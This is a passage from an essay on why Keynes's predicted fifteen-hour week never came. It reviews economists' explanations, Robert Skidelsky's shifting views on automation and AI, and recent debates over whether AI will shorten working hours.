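| 1.28 | 41% | −0.12 | 40 hours |
| 2 | 25% | −0.33 | 27 hours |
| 4.83 | 3.5% | −0.66 | 15 hours |

The elasticity is roughly the percentage change in hours for each 1% rise in pay. The fall from fifty hours to forty implies an elasticity of about −0.12, whereas a fall to fifteen hours would have required about −0.66. For hours to fall that far, extra money would have had to become almost worthless each time consumption doubled. Changing f changes the required s but not these two elasticities.

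In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2016), Boppart and Krusell use this model to illustrate how hours can fall steadily as productivity grows. In data for 25 countries from 1870 to 1998, hours per head fell by a little under 0.5% a year. They conclude that the income effect has slightly outweighed the substitution effect, and that Keynes was "wildly off" about the size of the fall but right about its direction. Even at 0.5% a year, a fifty-hour week would take about 240 years to shrink to fifteen.

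Hours worked per head in the United States have not fallen since the war, but Boppart and Krusell attribute this to a rise in the share of people who work. In their series, hours per worker kept falling by about 0.2% a year between 1970 and 2015.

This makes the missing leisure less puzzling, since stable preferences could produce a slow decline in working hours over 150 years without people becoming greedier. But the model doesn't explain why people have those preferences. The Skidelskys could answer that s is as low as it is because people's wants keep growing.

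### Did Keynes misjudge what people want?

In *Back to the Future with Keynes* (2008), Lee Ohanian argues that Keynes greatly overestimated how much extra leisure people would choose as they grew richer. American hours per head fell by about 10% between 1889 and 1929. At that rate they would have fallen another 23% by 2029, whereas Keynes forecast a fall of about two-thirds. Ohanian also built a growth model with a "bliss point", a level of consumption beyond which people want no more, and fitted it to American hours in 1889 and 1929. In the model, hours fall by 54% between 1929 and 2029.

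Keynes's forecast was not absurd for someone who believed in satiation. Ohanian and the Skidelskys agree that because hours fell much less than he predicted, people probably don't stop wanting more at anything near today's incomes. Ohanian considers this desire for more an ordinary preference, while the Skidelskys consider it a vice. He also attributes the fall in European hours since the 1960s to taxes and labour-market rules, not to wealth. If he is right, the fall is good evidence that policy can shorten hours, but poor evidence that Europeans feel they have enough.

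Becker and Rayo (2008), in *Why Keynes underestimated consumption and overestimated leisure for the long run*, think the English gentlemen of Keynes's day misled him. These men lived on income from property, so they lost no pay by spending an afternoon at the club. They therefore experienced the income effect with almost no substitution effect. Harford (2015), in *The rewards for working hard are too big for Keynes's vision*, contrasts them with an equally rich New York lawyer who bills by the hour and works constantly. Becker and Rayo also mention oil-rich Gulf states, where citizens are said to work three or four hours a day, but give no data.

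Their other argument is that evolution made people's satisfaction depend on how their consumption compares with their own past and with other people's, so the standard rises as incomes do. Suppose, in the formula above, that people care only about consumption relative to the average, c/a. An extra pound is then worth c^(−s) × a^(s−1). If everyone's pay rises together, c stays equal to a, and the pound is worth 1/c whatever the value of s. This is the same as setting s to 1 in the original model, so hours stay constant however rich people become.

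This explanation is close to the Skidelskys' status race, and neither easily explains why working hours fell for a century before 1970. But it makes the Skidelskys' remedy look less promising, because curbs on advertising would not undo evolution. Becker and Rayo add that Keynes ignored new goods such as televisions, computers and medical treatments. People can want medical treatment for a longer, healthier life without comparing themselves with anyone.

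The Skidelskys use capitalism to explain why wants grew stronger. Bates objects that advertising was already everywhere in the 1950s and 1960s, while working hours were falling. This is a serious problem for the timing in their explanation, because they would have to show that advertising became more effective at about the time hours stopped falling. Friedman notes that economists have never settled whether advertising raises total demand as much as its critics believe.

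### Or did the rewards for work change?

Freeman thinks Keynes underestimated incentives. Suppose five extra hours a week raise someone's chance of promotion by ten percentage points. The extra hours bring an expected £1,000 a year if the promotion is worth £10,000 a year, and £5,000 if it is worth £50,000. A wider pay gap therefore increases the reward for long hours without making the worker any richer now, so no income effect offsets it.

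Freeman cites experiments in which people competing for prizes tried harder as the prizes became more unequal, up to a point. He also reports that 10.2 million Americans did unpaid work at home in 2004 on top of their paid hours, averaging 6.8 hours a week, and suggests that many hoped to win promotion or avoid dismissal. In 2006, the German union IG Metall agreed to extend the working week at Volkswagen from 29 hours to 33 or 34 for no extra pay, because the company would otherwise have moved jobs abroad.

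The Skidelskys use some of Freeman's evidence on inequality, but his explanation doesn't require people's wants to be insatiable. A worker with modest wants might work long hours to keep a job. Freeman also disagrees with the Skidelskys about values. He is glad Keynes was wrong, because he thinks there is much left to learn and improve.

Friedman argues that most Americans never received the gains. In 2013 dollars, the average hourly wage of non-supervisory workers outside farming rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, then fell to $20.13 by 2013. If the elasticity of hours with respect to wages is −0.12, a 5% fall in pay would lengthen a 38.5-hour week by about a quarter of an hour. On these figures, there was no reason to expect a shorter week after 1973.

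Family incomes did rise a little after 1973, so Friedman would still have expected working hours to fall somewhat. To explain why they didn't, he adds habit, comparison with others and network effects. A telephone, for example, was once a luxury, but people without one are cut off when everyone else has one. Habit and comparison are close to the Skidelskys' own account, but network effects are different because people need a phone, or a car in a city built for cars, even if it brings them no status.

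Stagnant pay can't explain why people whose pay soared work long hours. Harford cites a survey by Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, who found that American men and women generally gained leisure between 1965 and 2005, except for the best educated and highest paid. In Government Executive (2016), Friedman suggested that many top earners work long hours because they love what they do. Freeman's incentives would also explain the long hours, and so would insatiability.

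### What would separate insatiability from stagnant pay?

The most useful evidence would come from ordinary workers whose pay kept rising. They should have kept cutting their hours if stagnant pay is the main reason hours stopped falling, but taken nearly all the gain as income if the main reason is insatiable wants. Boppart and Krusell found that across 21 countries between 1955 and 2010, hours generally fell fastest where productivity grew fastest, with South Korea the exception. This is some evidence for the pay explanation, but productivity can rise without typical wages rising, and taxes and labour laws also differed between these countries. A better test would compare median hourly pay and hours worked for the same groups of workers.

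Studying windfalls would help to show whether people work long hours because they are insatiable or because of the incentives Freeman describes. An inheritance makes people richer without changing what they earn for an extra hour of work, so it isolates the income effect. If middle earners cut their hours sharply after inheriting money, it would be hard to call them insatiable. If they kept their hours and spent the money, the Skidelskys' case would be stronger, though researchers would have to rule out that they enjoyed their work or that their employers refused them shorter hours.

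Employers could also let staff choose between each year's pay rise and the equivalent in time off, with no effect on promotion. Workers who chose time off would show that stagnant pay or a lack of choice had kept them from working less. If most took the money year after year, even when their colleagues had the same offer, stagnant pay would be a much less convincing explanation.

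## How has the argument been used in debates about automation and AI?

Robert Skidelsky often returned to Keynes's forecast after the book came out, usually to ask what would happen as machines did more of the work. His explanation for the missing leisure kept changing. In *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 column for Project Syndicate, he argued that automation had given leisure to the wrong people. Most people with jobs still worked about 40 hours a week, while a growing minority had no job or fewer hours than they wanted. He blamed this mainly on the well-off, who had taken most of the productivity gains of the previous thirty years, and secondarily on the desire to consume, which capitalism intensifies. *How Much Is Enough?*, published the same year, gives insatiability a larger role in the explanation.

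The column warned that people could not go on saving labour faster than they found new uses for it. Society would split into a minority of producers, professionals and speculators and a majority of "drones and unemployables". Skidelsky reported that most experts expected the jobless group to grow. Unemployment in Britain fell instead. By 2019 he was saying that the country had full employment on the headline figures, though many of the new jobs were part-time and in low-productivity sectors such as retail. He thought the latest automation had so far done little good or harm.

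### The 2019 report on working hours

That later assessment comes from *How to achieve shorter working hours* (2019), which Skidelsky wrote with his research assistant Rachel Kay at the request of John McDonnell, then Labour's shadow chancellor. It uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A pin factory makes all the pins the world needs in an eight-hour day, and then an invention doubles what each worker can make. Everyone could now work four hours for the same pay. But the owner could also sack half the workforce and keep the rest working eight hours, and Skidelsky saw nothing in the market that would automatically prevent this.

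On this view, British hours stopped falling around 1980 because workers lost bargaining power. The big reductions, in 1919 and after the Second World War, had come when unions were strong. Skidelsky also blamed slow productivity growth. This explanation is less convincing because, on the report's own figures, output per hour grew by 2.3% a year between 1979 and 2007, or almost 90% in total, yet full-time hours stagnated. The report puts growth after 2008 at only 0.4% a year, but the revised official data that Taylor describes suggest a milder slowdown.

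The report hardly mentions insatiability, apart from a footnote saying that Keynes overlooked how much people care about relative income. In *How to work less*, an article about the report, Skidelsky called it "reasonable to assume that people haven't been getting a lot greedier since 1980". He thereby conceded much of the objection about timing that Bates had raised against the book.

His main proposal was a job guarantee. The government would offer work, at no less than the national living wage, to anyone who couldn't find it in the private sector. Employers could then no longer rely on fear of unemployment to hold wages down and hours up, and workers would have less reason to resist automation. He also wanted:

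- a 35-hour week in the public sector within ten years, without loss of pay
- forums in each sector where employers, unions and government would negotiate over automation and working time
- a legal duty on listed companies to forecast how new machinery would affect hours and jobs
- a right for employees of large firms to cut their hours and later return to full time.

In 2012 Robert Skidelsky wanted governments to lower maximum hours in most occupations. By 2019 he wanted working habits to change first, so that legal limits could follow. He rejected a national cap like France's 35-hour law, which he thought exceptions and loopholes had made largely ineffective.

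The BBC's *Four-day work week unrealistic, says Labour-commissioned report* quoted the free-market Adam Smith Institute's reply that people forced to work less "will inevitably earn less". Whether they would depends on how fast productivity grows. To cut a 42.5-hour week, the British full-time average in the report, to 35 hours on the same pay, workers would have to produce about 21% more per hour. If productivity grew by 0.4% a year, this would take nearly fifty years. At 1.3%, the revised official rate for 2009 to 2019, it would take about fifteen, and workers would get no real pay rise in the meantime. To meet Skidelsky's ten-year target, productivity would have to grow by about 2% a year.

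By February 2022 Robert Skidelsky had become much less favourable to shorter hours. He wrote in the Daily Mail that it was "deluded" to see a four-day week as anything but a looming disaster for Britain. *Rejoinder to Robert Skidelsky*, from the Progressive Economy Forum, which had helped publish his 2019 report, objects that he compared hours only with Keynes's fifteen-hour week and so ignored how far they had fallen since the early nineteenth century. It also denies that workers' demands are insatiable, arguing that workers want a fair share of what they produce.

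The complaint about Keynes's target may fairly apply to the newspaper article, but it doesn't apply to the 2019 report, which charts British working hours back to 1860 and lists what unions had won. The rejoinder calculates that hours would have reached 20 a week by 2021 if they had kept falling as they did between 1945 and 1975. The New Economics Foundation, which Skidelsky's report cites, extended the trend from 1946 to 1979 and got about 34. The two projections use nearly the same base years but differ by about fourteen hours, so neither is much of a guide to what was possible.

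### From shorter hours to a halt on AI

Skidelsky returned to the idea of insatiability in his 2023 book on technology. *The Machine Age* (2024), his summary of the book, argues that Keynes was wrong to ignore the difference between needs and wants, to treat work purely as a burden when it also gives life meaning, and to assume that everyone would share the gains. Skidelsky also wrote that insatiability "keeps machines in business", because people who always want more never feel that they have enough material goods to be happy.

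The second point makes automation more worrying than it was for Keynes, since people who lose their jobs may lose more than their pay. A review for the Society of Professional Economists (2024) questions this point, arguing that if jobs are getting worse, as Skidelsky says, more people may naturally come to see work as nothing but a burden.

His remedies also changed. In an early 2024 interview, *Robert Skidelsky on Keynes, AI, the future of work, and more*, he proposed taxing the wealthy to fund a universal basic income. The Skidelskys had recommended a basic income in 2012, but the 2019 report preferred paying people to work over paying them not to. He also described his personal response to AI as "neo-Luddism", by which he meant ending all investment in its development except for approved purposes such as relieving suffering. He didn't expect anyone to agree to this until after a disaster.

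This is in some tension with his view that the efficiency gains from machinery made a basic income affordable. The book's argument could resolve the tension, because if rich countries already produce enough for everyone to live well, they can share out what they have and do without the extra output that AI would bring. But that only works if people accept that they have enough, which the Skidelskys say capitalism prevents.

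Skidelsky's last article, *Keynes for Our Times* (2026), appeared in the IMF's magazine in June 2026, after his death on 15 April. It asks how much more growth, and of what kind, people need for the good life, and suggests that this question could guide the debate about AI. It does not discuss working hours.

### Do endless wants protect jobs?

Other writers on AI often start from Keynes's essay rather than from the Skidelskys' book. In *What Keynes' Famous 1930 Essay Got Right and Wrong* (2024), the economist Kaushik Basu thinks the forecast was far off but finds Keynes's hope for a more equitable society more relevant than ever. A March 2026 Jewish World Review column on Brink Lindsey's book *The Permanent Problem* discusses how people could use more leisure well, a question that Keynes and the Skidelskys also raised.

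The idea that wants have no limit also appears on both sides of the argument about jobs. Econlib's *AI Technology and Work* presents it as reassuring. Washing machines saved women many hours of housework, and many of them used the time to take paid jobs and satisfy other desires. The article predicts that generative AI will repeat the pattern, destroying some jobs while people discover new ones. The washing machine example is a little awkward, since British households were spending more time on housework when the Skidelskys wrote than in 1961. Jericho presents a similar history as a disappointment, in which wants grew along with productivity and people kept working to pay for them.

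These two conclusions share the premise that people keep working because they keep wanting new things, but differ on whether this is good. Both also depend on the assumption that meeting those wants will require human work.

That assumption was safe when machines could do only a few tasks, but it isn't a law of economics. Suppose a machine costs £50 an hour to run and does in six minutes what takes a person an hour. The work costs £5 by machine, so no employer will pay a person more than £5 an hour to do it. If the running cost drops to £1 an hour, the most a person can earn drops to 10p an hour. Even if people want ten times as much of the work done, the wage won't rise as long as firms can cheaply add more machines.

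Two things could keep people in paid work even if machines can do their jobs. If machines are in short supply, using one for this task means taking it away from another task, and firms will bid up the price of machines until people are worth hiring again. Customers may also pay extra for a person. If they will pay £20 an hour more for a human tutor than for a machine, the tutor can earn £20 an hour even if the machine costs next to nothing.

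The washing machine is weak evidence about AI because it could not do the jobs women took outside the home. In 2019 Skidelsky's report listed original thinking among the tasks machines were least likely to take over. By 2026, according to the Jewish World Review column, the political scientist Yascha Mounk had shown that AI could write a respectable paper in political theory.

### What would stay scarce?

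Positional goods would remain scarce even if machines made nearly everything else. A machine may copy an Old Master perfectly, but it can't produce a second original or make room for everybody on a quiet beach. Competition for such goods wouldn't provide much work, though. When everyone gets richer, the price of a house by the sea goes up, which benefits its owner but creates no jobs.

Personal services are more promising, because they take up somebody's time and customers may value them for that reason. In his 2019 report, Skidelsky doubts that replacing a human nurse with a robot makes care more effective. If every adult bought ten hours a week of another person's undivided attention, this would create ten hours of work per adult. Teaching a class of twenty takes only a twentieth as much time per pupil as teaching each one individually. Handmade goods could add a good deal of work, since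 a jumper might take forty hours to knit and no time to receive. Even so, it is easier to imagine all this filling Keynes's fifteen-hour week than a forty-hour one.

Competition for status might push the figure up. If human labour became the only expensive input left, being waited on by people would be an obvious Veblen good. Harrod expected servants to become scarcer as wealth evened out, but if AI concentrated wealth instead, the owners could easily find staff. The craving for status that the Skidelskys deplore would then keep people in work, though perhaps not work they would choose.

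### Is unemployment just leisure badly shared?

Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's argument that 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. The arithmetic is right, since 60 people working five days a week and 100 people working three days both do 300 days of work. Tabarrok adds that work took up about 30% of a person's life in 1870 and takes up about 10% now, and he would welcome a fall to 5%.

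In one outcome, everyone has a wage and a long weekend. In the other, 40 people have no wage, and their need for work weakens the bargaining position of the 60 who have it. Unemployed people have time off, but they may spend it looking for a job and worrying about rent, which is not what the Skidelskys mean by leisure. In a 2023 lecture, *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI*, Skidelsky said that job displacement "promises leisure but threatens uselessness". A Project Syndicate column arguing for a basic income points out that topping up low wages doesn't solve this, because people without jobs have no wages to top up.

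The American economist Dean Baker thinks governments could choose a shorter working week. In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, Baker (2026) responds to Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who had said that AI would take people's jobs. He imagines 150 million Americans each working 1,800 hours a year. If AI raised productivity by a third, he says, they could produce the same output in 1,200 hours each, and nobody would need to lose a job. His arithmetic is wrong, because a one-third rise would cut hours only to 1,350, and reaching 1,200 would take a 50% rise. But Germans already work about 1,350 hours a year, so the error does little to weaken his argument.

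The example also leaves out pay, which is a bigger gap. Hourly pay would have to rise by a third for workers on 1,350 hours to earn what they earned before. The whole gain from AI would then go to workers, who would take all of it as time off. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, doubts that employers would agree. According to Futurism, he expects a four-day week to come with four days' pay, because American workers have received little of the gain from productivity growth since the 1970s.

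Jericho makes a similar complaint about Australia, where productivity has risen by 56% since 1991 but real hourly earnings by only 42%. Lagging pay doesn't fully explain why Keynes's forecast failed, though. With 42% more per hour, an average worker could have earned the same real income as in 1991 while working 30% fewer hours. Employers may not have offered that choice, but quite possibly few people would have taken it anyway.

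### Is AI shortening the working week?

Some well-known executives think AI will shorten the working week. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, foresees a week of three and a half or four days within a few decades. Bill Gates has suggested a two-day week. The Amazon founder Jeff Bezos said AI could let some people support a family on three days' work a week.

Dan Schawbel, who has researched four-day weeks for seven years, thinks predictions that AI will bring a four-day week are almost certainly wrong. In *AI will not give you Fridays off*, Schawbel (2026) points out that the average American working week shortened only from 38 hours in 1950 to 34 now, even though the personal computer and the internet arrived in that time. He expects companies to fill any time AI saves with new tasks. Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, similarly told Fortune that businesses facing high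 costs can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours.

Schawbel's evidence is more favorable to shorter weeks than his forecast is. He describes a six-month trial in which more than 900 workers at 33 businesses worked 80% of their usual time for full pay. Afterwards, 97% of the workers wanted to continue, and none of the companies planned to stop. Of the workers, 42% said they would need a pay rise of between 26% and 50% to return to five days, and 13% said no amount of money would persuade them.

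Going from four days to five is 25% more work, so a 25% rise would pay for the fifth day at the same rate as the other four. More than half of the workers wanted a better rate than that or refused altogether. People with insatiable wants, who always put more money ahead of more time, wouldn't answer this way. But the question was hypothetical, and the workers had just received a day off without losing any pay. The firms that volunteer for such a trial are also probably the ones that find it easiest.

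The trial is also a poor guide to AI, because these employers had agreed to shorten the week before anyone found ways to save time. With AI, the saving usually comes first, and the employer then decides what to do with it. Fortune's article on Tabarrok describes work that once took eight hours and now takes as little as two, and says companies aren't giving those hours back to workers. The article covers particular workplaces, so it doesn't establish how much of the saved time generally becomes extra output, higher pay or rest. National averages of working hours can't show this either, because they combine people who use AI with people who don't.

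Researchers have paid more attention to whether AI destroys jobs than to how it affects working hours. An economist writing for Big Think recalls giving a seminar on working time at MIT in the 1980s, after which a senior colleague suggested dropping the topic because only income mattered.

Data on unpaid work are thinner still. Coyle (2026), in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, notes that the annual American time-use survey is small and that most other rich countries run theirs less often. This matters for free time because AI can change how long people spend on chores as well as on their jobs. Americans spend the equivalent of six working days a year dealing with government bureaucracy, and Coyle thinks AI could reduce that. But digital technology has mostly moved tasks from paid workers to unpaid customers. If people do their tax returns with a chatbot instead of paying an accountant, the accountant's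 paid hours may fall while the customers spend more of their free time on the returns.
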